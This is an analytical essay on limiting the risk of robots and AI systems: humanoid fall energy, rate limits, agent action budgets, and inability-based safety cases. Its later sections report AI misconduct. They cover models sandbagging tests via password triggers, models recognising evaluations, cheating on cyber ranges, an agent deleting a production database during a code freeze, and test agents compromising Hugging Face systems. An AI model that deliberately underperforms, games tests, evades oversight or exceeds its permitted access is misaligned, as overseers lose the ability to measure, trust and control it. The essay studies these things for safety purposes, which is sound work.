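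The top of the robot moves fastest. The kinetic energy of a rod turning about one end is *mv*²/6, where *v* is the speed of the other end. Setting this equal to *mgL*/2 gives

*v* = √(3*gL*) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.73) = 7.1 m/s

The head would hit the floor at more than three times the robot's running speed. These figures are close to a worst case, because a real robot may crumple at the knees or catch itself with its arms, and it would usually hit a person before it finished falling. But the energy of the fall comes from gravity, so capping motor force doesn't reduce it.

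Overpowering the robot could even cause the fall. Suppose its feet extend 10 centimeters behind its center of mass and someone pushes it backward at a height of 1.3 meters. It starts to tip at

57 × 9.81 × 0.10 / 1.3 = 43 N

unless it takes a step. Musk was probably right that an adult could defeat such a robot, since 43 newtons is a gentle push. The person in danger would be whoever was standing behind it.

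Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, argued in a 2025 essay that larger humanoids are much more dangerous, and advised people to stay at least 3 meters away from a full-size walking robot. If every dimension of a robot doubles, its mass increases eightfold and its center of mass has twice as far to fall, so the energy of a fall increases sixteenfold. Harmless falls by small humanoids in demonstrations are therefore weak evidence about the safety of adult-sized ones. Brooks's 3 meters is cautious but defensible, since a robot 1.8 meters tall can hit someone almost 2 meters away by falling over, and farther if its arms are stretched out.

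A better emergency stop would have the robot crouch or sit before it cuts the power, because halving the height of its center of mass would halve the energy of the fall. But the balance software would then have to keep working during the emergency, even when a fault in that software is the reason for the stop. Designers have to choose between an immediate stop that makes the robot fall and a slower one that relies on software that may be faulty.

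### Too many places to measure

An installer can list the places where a fixed arm could hit or trap someone. A humanoid moves from room to room, and it can hit someone with its hands, elbows, head, knees or feet, or trap a finger in its joints. The same movement may be harmless in the middle of a kitchen and dangerous when a child is standing between the robot and a cupboard.

Kirschner and colleagues needed 0.87 hours to test one body part at one position of a robot arm. Suppose a humanoid has 12 places that could strike someone, and testers check each against 6 parts of the human body in 5 postures:

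12 × 6 × 5 × 0.87 = 313 hours

That is about eight working weeks for a single software version, without any tests of falls or carried objects. If a learned control system can choose movements that nobody programmed, five postures are probably too few. A force limit in each joint would help, but when a robot stumbles, its body weight adds to the force from its motors.

### NEO's argument from low mass

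Some makers still argue that their robots are safe because of how they are built. The best-known example is NEO, a $20,000 home robot from 1X. It weighs about 30 kilograms, and its motors pull on tendons instead of driving the joints through heavy gearboxes.

A low gear ratio helps because gears make a motor seem heavier to whatever the limb hits. A gearbox that multiplies torque by *N* multiplies the motor's apparent inertia by *N*². A person struck by the limb feels 10,000 times the motor's inertia at a ratio of 100 to 1, compared with 100 times at 10 to 1. A lightly geared limb is also easier for a person to push back.

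Lens and von Stryk's cable-driven arm could clamp only weakly, which supports the general idea, but it struck with much more force than it clamped. The arm weighed 4 kilograms and was fixed in place, so those results can't replace measurements of a walking robot more than seven times as heavy.

The table compares NEO with the planned Tesla Bot and Unitree's standard H2. The calculations use ISO's values for the chest and treat each robot as a solid block in a collision and as a uniform rod in a fall. They also assume that a trapped person can't move at all.

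| Robot | Mass (kg) | Height (m) | Speed limit, chest free (m/s) | Speed limit, chest trapped (m/s) | Energy of a fall (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | 30 | 1.68 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 250 |
| Tesla Bot, as planned | 57 | 1.73 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 480 |
| Unitree H2 | 70 | 1.80 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 620 |

NEO's low mass roughly halves the energy of a fall compared with the Tesla Bot. But it raises the permitted speed by only about 17 percent for contact with the chest of a person who is free to move, because the person's own mass already limits the force. All three robots would have to move very slowly near people to comply, unless padding or compliant joints made contact much softer than in this simple model.

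1X advertises that NEO can lift about 70 kilograms, slightly more than Tesla planned for its robot and more than twice NEO's own weight. The argument for its safety therefore rests mostly on light limbs and soft contact, and doesn't imply that a person could always overpower it. To support that argument, 1X would need to measure how hard the hands can clamp, how hard each limb can strike, and what happens when the robot falls on someone.

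### Two draft standards

ISO is working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that need active control to stay upright. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review, a fairly early stage. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. Novanta, a supplier with a seat in the working group, says the standard is meant to define safety outcomes and leave the technical solution to manufacturers.

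The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It does not apply to household robots, or to robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A second part, on installing these robots for particular tasks, is still to come.

Home robots fall under a different standard, ISO 13482, which covers service robots. By June 2026, ISO had registered the final draft of a new edition for formal approval. The draft sets safety requirements based on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots.

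ISO's public summaries of the two drafts contain no numerical limits on force, speed or mass, although the full texts may. A single limit for all humanoids would probably repeat the mistake of the 2006 cap on robot arms. Limits for particular kinds of contact, together with a required fall test, would be more useful. Outcome-based rules can work without such limits only if manufacturers must publish their measurements.

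An IEEE study group concluded in September 2025 that humanoids still needed agreed measures of stability and standards for how they respond to a fall. Oitzman (2025), in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, reports that the group's leader, Aaron Prather, expected finished standards to take another 18 to 36 months (March 2027 to September 2028). Oitzman concluded that companies could not safely put humanoids to work alongside people until the standards were finished, and that the wait would ease the pressure to rush them to market.

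The wait for standards has not slowed production much. If Tesla built 300 robots a week, it would make about 25,000 between December 2026 and mid-2028. Until the standards are published, each manufacturer has to decide largely for itself how hard its robot may hit someone, as companies installing robot arms did between 2011 and 2016.

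## 2020 to 2026: rate limits on AI services

A rate limit is the maximum number of requests or actions that a service accepts in a given time. Like the speed setting on a cobot, it enforces a ceiling well below what the system can do. Slowing a robot arm makes it hit less hard, but a rate limit reduces only the number of answers a customer can get from a chatbot, not their quality.

### Windows and buckets

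The simplest rate limit caps requests in a fixed window, for example at 50 per calendar day, and resets the count when the window ends. A user can send 50 requests just before midnight and 50 just after, for a total of 100 in a few minutes.

A token bucket limits how many requests a user can send in a given period. The "tokens" here are permits, not the word fragments that AI companies use to measure text. Each request uses one permit, and new permits arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full. If the bucket holds *b* permits and gains *r* per hour, a user can send at most *b* + *rt* requests in *t* hours. A bucket that holds 5 permits and gains 50 a day allows a burst of 5 requests and at most 55 in a day. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a guide for developers, describes a system of this kind and warns that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second.

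A rate limit can support three safety claims:

- Less total harm. A spammer with 50 messages a day does less damage than one with 50,000.
- Fewer attempts at something that usually fails, such as tricking a model into breaking its rules.
- Time for people to notice. If a company needs two hours to spot an abusive account, a steady 50 requests a day lets about 4 through in the meantime, and 5,000 a minute lets through 600,000.

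A fixed daily window is little help with the third, because a user can send all 50 requests in the first minute.

### Fifty attempts or three thousand

Suppose someone is trying to get forbidden instructions out of a chatbot, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attacker who makes 50 attempts in a day has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding that day. With 300 attempts the chance is 26 percent, and with ten accounts making 300 attempts each it is 95 percent. An attacker who keeps to 50 attempts a day for a month makes 1,500 and has a 78 percent chance. A daily limit therefore mostly delays success, and the delay helps only if somebody uses it to catch the attacker or fix the weakness.

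The independence assumption can understate the risk from repeated attempts, because attackers learn from their failures. If every failure raised the next attempt's chance by 0.0001, the chance of success within 50 attempts would be 16 percent instead of 5, and within 300 it would be 99 percent. The assumption can also overstate the risk. If one attacker in a thousand knows a trick that always works and the rest know nothing useful, the average chance on a first attempt is still 0.001, but the limit makes no difference, because the first attacker succeeds immediately and the others never do. Once someone publishes a working trick, everyone else needs only one attempt.

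### OpenAI's rules for GPT-3

In June 2020, OpenAI opened access to GPT-3, a model that continues any text it receives. It reviewed every application built on the model before launch and listed limits on the length of inputs and outputs among the measures that could make open-ended text generation safer. In March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), the company also required developers to add protections such as rate limits, user verification or human review. By then GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day.

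Some caps were very tight. *Content Completer requirements library*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a ban on tools that write more than about two sentences (30 tokens) on a topic of the user's choosing. Another thread, *Confused with the use case guideline*, quotes a 150-token maximum on a summarizer's input. A developer there understood from a reply that an application might be allowed to split a 600-token text into four calls, which would have largely removed the limit in practice.

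Developers also noticed that the caps did not apply to everyone. In *Conversion.ai is not following api guidelines for generating text*, jan.buzan.1997 complained that a competitor was generating more than 150 tokens at a time. OpenAI's staff replied that they had some flexibility on token limits "when other safety mechanisms can be met". That can be a good reason for an exception, but competitors saw only the longer texts, and some asked OpenAI to relax the rules for everybody.

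OpenAI did relax its controls, in several steps:

- On November 18, 2021, OpenAI (2021) ended the waitlist for access and credited its progress with safeguards, including a free content filter.
- On October 25, 2022, it stopped making developers wait for approval after they submitted an application, provided they followed its policies. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) describes this as a move to an "outcomes-based approach".
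- On November 9, 2022, it stopped requiring developers to register applications and said it would look for violations with automated and manual monitoring instead.
- In March 2023, it announced the end of review before launch, "unlocked by improving our automated monitoring", in OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*.

The case against the length caps was good. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that the company capped outputs because it worried about influence operations, which had previously relied on people writing long texts. A pilot study of longer outputs then found that the caps "had little effect on policy violations". Much of the misuse OpenAI encountered was of other kinds, such as spam for dubious medical products, and it came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk. The threshold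 premise was wrong because the harm didn't require long texts. However, OpenAI gave no figures from the pilot, and in 2026 its *Safety best practices* still told developers that limiting output "helps reduce the chance of misuse".

The argument for ending review was weaker. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps*, OpenAI said that it had approved the overwhelming majority of applications and that its monitoring had improved significantly. A high approval rate doesn't show that review was useless, since the few rejected applications may have been the dangerous ones, and the prospect of review may have deterred others. Monitoring can replace review, but it works only after an application has users. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also gave a commercial reason, saying that a major focus was how to become "super friendly to developers".

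### Bing Chat's turn limits

In February 2023, Microsoft released a preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot in its search engine, without a cap on conversations. After the first week, Microsoft reported that a few sessions had lasted two hours and that the model sometimes picked up a tone from the user that the company hadn't intended. Prakash (2023) describes how the chatbot told a *Washington Post* journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry".

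On February 17, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. Microsoft said it set the cap because very long sessions could confuse the model. It began raising the cap four days later.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Reason or context |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | Long sessions confused the model |
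| February 21 | 6 | 60 | Users asked for longer chats |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 | Increase promised on February 21; searches no longer counted |
| After February 24 | 8 | 100 | Users were still seeing slowdowns and errors |
| By March 8 | 8 | 120 | Disclosed in an apology for a fault that had cut sessions to 6 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | "Steady progress" with quality |
| March 14 (reported) | 15 | 150 | No reason in the announcement |
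| March 25 | 20 | 200 | Reported without a reason |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 | No reason in the announcement |

The session limit thus rose sixfold in 104 days. In the February 21 post, which TipRanks quotes, Microsoft said that the original cap was a response to "a handful of cases" and that it was working on a responsible way to bring back longer chats. But it gave demand as the reason for the first increase. Microsoft made its clearest appeal to quality on March 8, when executive Yusuf Mehdi wrote that engineering progress gave the company "confidence to expand the testing", as Digital Trends (2023) reported. He gave no figure for how often long chats still went wrong. Microsoft announced the next increase, to 15 turns, alongside one other item, faster replies; Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Sidebar In Stable Edge Browser & Bing Chat Limits Increase With* (2023) reproduces the announcement.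 Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* recorded the increase to 20. The June announcement, in Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023), called the change "good news".

By June the session limit restricted very few chats. Microsoft had said in February that only about 1 percent of chats contained 50 or more messages. If each turn counts as two messages, a 30-turn session has 60, which is longer than almost all chats before the cap was introduced. Protection against confusion in long chats therefore had to come from improvements to the model. Microsoft may well have made such improvements, but its announcements of higher limits include no test that would show them.

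The daily cap is harder to connect to the stated problem. Clicking a broom icon cleared the model's memory of the conversation, so ten short sessions were no more confusing to it than one. The cap probably served another purpose. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reported the increase to 100 turns a day. When Microsoft raised the session limit to 8 turns but left the daily cap at 100, gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* suggested that overloaded servers might be the reason the cap stayed the same. Microsoft then quietly raised the cap to 120, and the news came out in an apology, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns as Microsoft continues to expand*.

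### When the real constraint is computing power

OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives three purposes for its current limits: preventing abuse, sharing access fairly and managing the load on its servers. Only the first is about safety, and even there the example is someone flooding the service with requests. Anthropic likewise says its limits reduce misuse and manage capacity.

Capacity seems to explain most of the increases. In 2023 the default limit for GPT-4 was 200 requests and 40,000 tokens a minute, and OpenAI was refusing to raise it because it lacked capacity, according to Geeky Gadgets. In late 2026, a customer who has bought $5 of credit gets 5,000 requests and 1 million tokens a minute on OpenAI's Astra models, 25 times as many of each. Total purchases of $500 raise the limits to 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens a minute.

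Anthropic's limits also rise with use. In October 2025, Anthropic moved customers to higher tiers automatically when they reached certain thresholds. A year later, its entry tier for established customers allowed 4,000 requests a minute on the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models, compared with 1,000 on their predecessors. Generous limits help to sell a model because a developer whose product keeps hitting a limit can switch to another provider, though neither company gives competition as its reason for raising them.

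None of these numbers is a plausible threshold for harm. At 5,000 requests a minute, one account could make 7.2 million attempts a day, and if one in a thousand succeeded, that would be 7,200 successes. OpenAI's monthly usage limit of $500 at that tier would stop most customers much sooner, but it is a limit on spending.

The published limit can also understate what a customer can do. Anthropic doesn't count text that the model rereads from a cache, so a customer limited to 2 million input tokens a minute can use 10 million if 80 percent of them come from the cache. This is harmless if the limit exists to protect servers, since cached text takes less work to process, but it weakens a limit meant to restrict how much material someone can feed to the model.

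When a rate limit serves both to manage capacity and to limit risk, people outside the company can't tell whether raising it removes a safeguard. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, has the same request limit in the entry tier as the smaller 5.5 models but only a quarter of the input tokens. The lower token limit could reflect the cost of running a large model or caution about what it can do. If Anthropic quadrupled it after buying more chips, even its own staff might not know whether they had removed a safeguard, unless someone had recorded the reason for the original limit.

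Using the same limit for several purposes also makes payment a test of trustworthiness. Anthropic starts some new customers on lower limits to prevent fraud and raises the limits automatically as those customers build up a usage history. A history of paid use is decent evidence that an account isn't disposable, but it is little help in predicting what the customer will ask for next.

A limit set for safety would look more like the one OpenAI recommends to developers. OpenAI applies its own limits to whole organizations, but it advises developers to cap each of their users separately and to consider a hard stop or a manual review for anyone who exceeds the cap. With manual review, a person can examine the account during the delay the limit creates.

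### Action budgets for agents

An AI agent can take hundreds of actions to answer one request, so limiting the number of requests does little to restrict it. Researchers have therefore proposed budgets for the actions themselves. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that help run computer networks, sets budgets for tool calls, text, time and the risk of a harmful change. An agent that reaches a limit has to stop, hand over to a person or undo its work. The paper describes knowing when to stop as "part of the safety case".

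*RATION* (2026) takes an agent's limits from the user's request. A user who asks for three train tickets at no more than $40 each has set a per-action limit of $40 and a total limit of three purchases, so the agent can spend at most $120. The model that extracts these limits has instructions not to invent any, which keeps the agent useful but does not protect a user who forgot to mention a maximum.

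Enforcing a budget is harder than stating one. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. It proposes reserving the highest likely cost of each call in advance and refusing any call that would push the total over the cap. This guarantees the cap only if the AI provider reports usage accurately, respects the maximum output length and keeps its prices fixed during the session. *Bounded Loops* (2026) had already proved its spending bounds when a defect was found in its enforcement. Everything an operator could inspect looked correct. Only asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement revealed the defect, and the same question is useful for any enforced ceiling.

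There is little evidence that budgets reduce harm. *Trident* (2026) describes a system that protects agents from malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, partly by limiting how many bits of information pass through the system. The researchers replayed recorded runs to estimate the effect of a 32-bit cap. With GPT-4.1 as the model and no user reviewing the agent's requests, the share of successful attacks fell from 4.1 to 3.1 percent, and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 54.2 to 49.0 percent. With other models, task completion fell by 8 to 15 percentage points. These estimates are rough because an agent told its remaining budget might have planned differently. When a user reviewed the requests, no attack succeeded even without a cap, which suggests that the budget is at best a backup.

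Budgets also cut off legitimate work. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test for agents, raised two output limits in November 2026 because the old ones had truncated successful work by models that reason at length before answering. As models take on longer tasks, a fixed budget stops more useful runs, and the people who set it will face pressure to raise it whether or not the risk has changed.

An action budget does little to prevent harm that takes only one action. In July 2025 an agent deleted a company's production database during a code freeze that it had acknowledged. Even a limit of one action an hour would have allowed the deletion; preventing it requires restrictions on access. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, accordingly treats rate limits as one layer among several and recommends limits on both short bursts and running totals. Limiting harm that accumulates over many actions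 requires counting the actions of every agent involved, and *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists coordinating budgets across agents, tools and tasks as an open problem.

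## 2014 to 2026: arguing that an AI model is not capable enough to do harm

Rate limits and action budgets restrict how much an AI system does. Developers have also made the more basic argument that a model can't do serious harm, however often anyone uses it, because it lacks the ability.

### Stunting and its dilemma

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "stunting" for deliberately limiting an AI's abilities, for instance by running it on slow hardware or withholding information from it. Stunting was one of his four methods of capability control, along with boxing (confining the AI), incentives to behave, and tripwires that shut the AI down if tests detect danger. According to an August 2014 summary of the book from IEET, a technology think tank, developers would have to apply such methods before an AI surpasses humans, because afterward it may be impossible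 to constrain.

Bostrom saw a dilemma in stunting an AI, because one with too little ability is useless and one with too much might improve itself until nobody can control it. The method works only if some level of ability is both useful and safe, and a developer can hit it. Vermeulen and Wisse came close to such a level for their robot arm. For AI it is harder to find because the useful and dangerous abilities overlap. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK AI Security Institute sees skill at cyberattacks as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A model that can find security flaws to fix them can also find them for an attacker.

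*Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, compares capability control to slowing down AI research because both help in the short term, while people look for a better solution.

The closest thing to stunting today is filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that this was effective and selective for protein models with downloadable weights, but that someone might be able to restore the ability with further training. Most developers have made their leading models as capable as they could rather than stunting them, and then tested whether the models were still too weak to be dangerous, so the limit is a measured ceiling.

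### From failed tests to a safety claim

In Clymer and colleagues' "inability" argument, a team of testers first lists ways that users, or the AI itself, could cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted the AI. The testers then design "proxy tasks", measurable tasks chosen so that a model unable to do them can't carry out the real plans either. The model must fail these tasks even after the testers have trained it to do them, and there must be evidence that such training reliably brings out what a model can do. The testers must also be about as good at finding dangerous uses as the people who will get access to the model.

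Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out a version for cyberattacks. It has four steps:

1. Risk models. Each one combines an attacker, a type of harm and a target. In the main example, the model helps someone with no technical expertise attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could.
2. Proxy tasks. The testers use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to obtain a hidden string of text from a practice system. Experiments with people at each skill level show what score would count as apprentice level.
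3. Test setup. The model may work alone or under a tester's supervision, or volunteers may attempt the tasks with its help.
4. Inference. If scores stay below apprentice level in every setup, and the tests brought out the model's full ability, the developer concludes that the model doesn't make the non-expert dangerous.

To limit the work, the developer tests the easiest risk models first, reasoning that an AI that can't help with the simplest attacks probably can't help with harder ones. People usually learn easy things first, but AI abilities follow that order less closely, so failing an easy test is weaker evidence than it looks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside testing company Irregular, found that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the challenges rated easy and 17 percent of those rated hard.

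In their template, Goemans and colleagues don't argue that a model is incapable of new kinds of attack, because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. For those attacks, the template relies on monitoring how people use the model and taking it offline if necessary. They also list objections to their own argument, which they call "defeaters". Harm could spread faster than monitoring can catch it, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product. It also has an incentive to choose proxy tasks that the model does badly, though outside review of the tasks would help with that.

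Relying on many claims also weakens a safety case. If a case rests on ten independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 percent. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their case as either true or false, but suggest that later versions assign probabilities.

### How much a failure proves

One success is enough to refute a claim of inability, but failures only make the claim more likely. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of completing a simulated attack. It would fail five times in a row with probability

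0.7⁵ = 0.17

so about one such model in six would look incapable after five attempts. Even ten failures in a row are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate of up to 26 percent. Tests this small are common because long runs are expensive. When the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* compared models on a simulated company network in April 2026, it had only five runs at the largest computing budget for several of them.

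A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, the institute's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. The model had gotten stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the institute warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

### Scores that rise with the computing budget

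A model that reasons and acts step by step can do more if it's allowed to work for longer. Testers usually limit this work by capping the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* describes the score as a lower bound on the model's ability if performance is still rising at the cap. Such a score is not enough to show that a model is incapable of harm, because that argument needs an upper bound.

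The institute measures cyber ability by "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Suppose a company decides that a horizon of 8 hours would be dangerous. A model that scores 2 hours on the smaller budget seems to have a fourfold safety margin, but on the larger budget it scores about 14 hours, well over the limit.

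A token budget can also be too small for any model to succeed. No model completed the institute's simulated company network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so all of them would have failed a test capped at 10 million and been judged incapable.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and concluded that fixed computing budgets can understate ability more as models advance. Extra computing didn't help on a benchmark of medical questions, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains appear largest in areas such as programming and hacking, where a model can check whether something worked and try again. These are also areas where companies most need a reliable upper bound on ability.

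### Models that underperform

Goemans and colleagues also considered "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In 2024 they thought it very unlikely that models of the time could do this. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) wrote that leading models already had many of the abilities needed for sandbagging, and ran a contest to find out whether testers could detect it.

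One team prepared five versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the team gave them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the testers. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly, flagging all three normal models and missing one of the two underperforming ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Guessing would have gotten two or three right on average.

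Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A single correct example of the test task restored the sandbagging models' full performance. This helps the inability argument, because a developer can measure a model's capability without knowing whether it was sandbagging. But the example had to come from the same kind of task, and for a dangerous task that no tester can do, there may be no correct example to train on. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models locked with a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag without being made to.

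A model that sandbags only on tests has to recognize them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a test transcript as more test-like than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. At each of the three companies whose closed models the study covered, the newest model did best. In an experiment by the AI Security Institute, an agent in a sealed test environment identified the institute by name.

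A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave. Test recognition is a greater concern when testing what a model chooses to do than when testing what it can do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

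Tests can also overstate a model's ability. The institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, and a model that cheats may score higher than its hacking skill warrants. For an inability argument, overestimating ability is safer than underestimating it. On present evidence, tests have missed far more ability because of small computing budgets than because models deliberately underperformed.

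### Margins and retesting

The usual answer to uncertain tests is a safety margin. Goemans and colleagues recommend thresholds low enough that a model could do somewhat better in real use than in the test and still not be dangerous. How long the margin lasts depends on how fast models improve. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that cyber time horizons doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A fourfold margin is two doublings, so new models would use it up in 16 months by the first estimate and in about 9 by the second. The next two leading models exceeded even the faster trend.

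The increase from 2 hours to 14 with a larger token budget is a factor of 7, or 2.8 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, that equals 13 months of progress, so a company that tests with too few tokens underestimates its model's capability by about a year of progress.

Clymer and colleagues propose that a safety case be valid only for a stated period, with a new assessment before anyone extends it, as in nuclear licensing. For AI, a fixed period is a poor guide to when a model needs retesting. Retraining and new tools invalidate old results, as Lee and colleagues pointed out, and a large fall in the price of computing can too. Even a single update can be enough to invalidate them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed the simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts and failed Cooling Tower. By May, a newer version under the same name had completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling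 Tower in 3 of 10, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports.

### Anthropic activates ASL-3

AI companies wrote the inability argument into their own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and links them to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of required protections. A model needs the next level of protection if it reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that it is "sufficiently far below" one. An inconclusive test therefore leads to more protection, which puts the burden of proof in the right place.

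Anthropic applied that rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had shown that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need the ASL-3 protections, but it could not yet determine whether Opus 4 did. It was concerned that the model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic released Opus 4 with the protections and said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

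To prevent misuse, the protections included classifiers, separate AI systems that checked the model's inputs and outputs and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related material. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find "universal jailbreaks", tricks that reliably get forbidden answers to a long series of questions. It introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

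One of these controls limited the rate of outgoing data to slow the theft of model weights, which are very large files. If the weights take up 1 terabyte, copying them takes about 17 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second, but about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic described its version of this control as preliminary.

Anthropic also acknowledged the limits of ASL-3, which is meant to stop skilled criminals and terrorists but not the most capable states. The standard doesn't try to prevent every jailbreak, and Anthropic expected people to find new ones. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work on the standard before any model required it. Otherwise, Anthropic would have had to delay Opus 4 or release the model on an argument the company could no longer support.

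Anthropic still argued from inability at the next level up, saying it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and that its latest policy contained no public definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. That may explain the change, but outsiders still can't check a claim that a model is below a threshold if the company hasn't told them where the threshold is.

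### OpenAI goes from "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has similar thresholds. OpenAI was preparing for its models to reach the "High" level in biology in June 2025, and in February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High for cyberattacks. Above High is Critical. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it meets either of two conditions:

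- it can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help;
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) reports that a few days of test results made the company doubt that its upcoming model Astra was below the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the threshold.

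Losing the inability argument affected development as well as release. While models were weak, a company could train and test them without much fear of what they might do, but this was no longer true by the summer of 2026. Agents in one of OpenAI's cyber tests had compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and agents in a test at the AI Security Institute took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. The two-week pause included part of Astra's training, although Astra was not involved in the incident.

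Before releasing Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse more harmful requests, added monitoring of its reasoning and actions, and restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to approved testers. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The cyber-range record, April to December 2026

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can safely run attacks. The AI Security Institute used three in 2026. The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower includes an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the hardest, has much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The table shows how often each model completed a range.

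| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | never |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | never |
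| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Before April, no model had completed The Last Ones. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two Astra models found unintended routes through the hardest range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Constantin reports, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, amounts that most criminals could afford.

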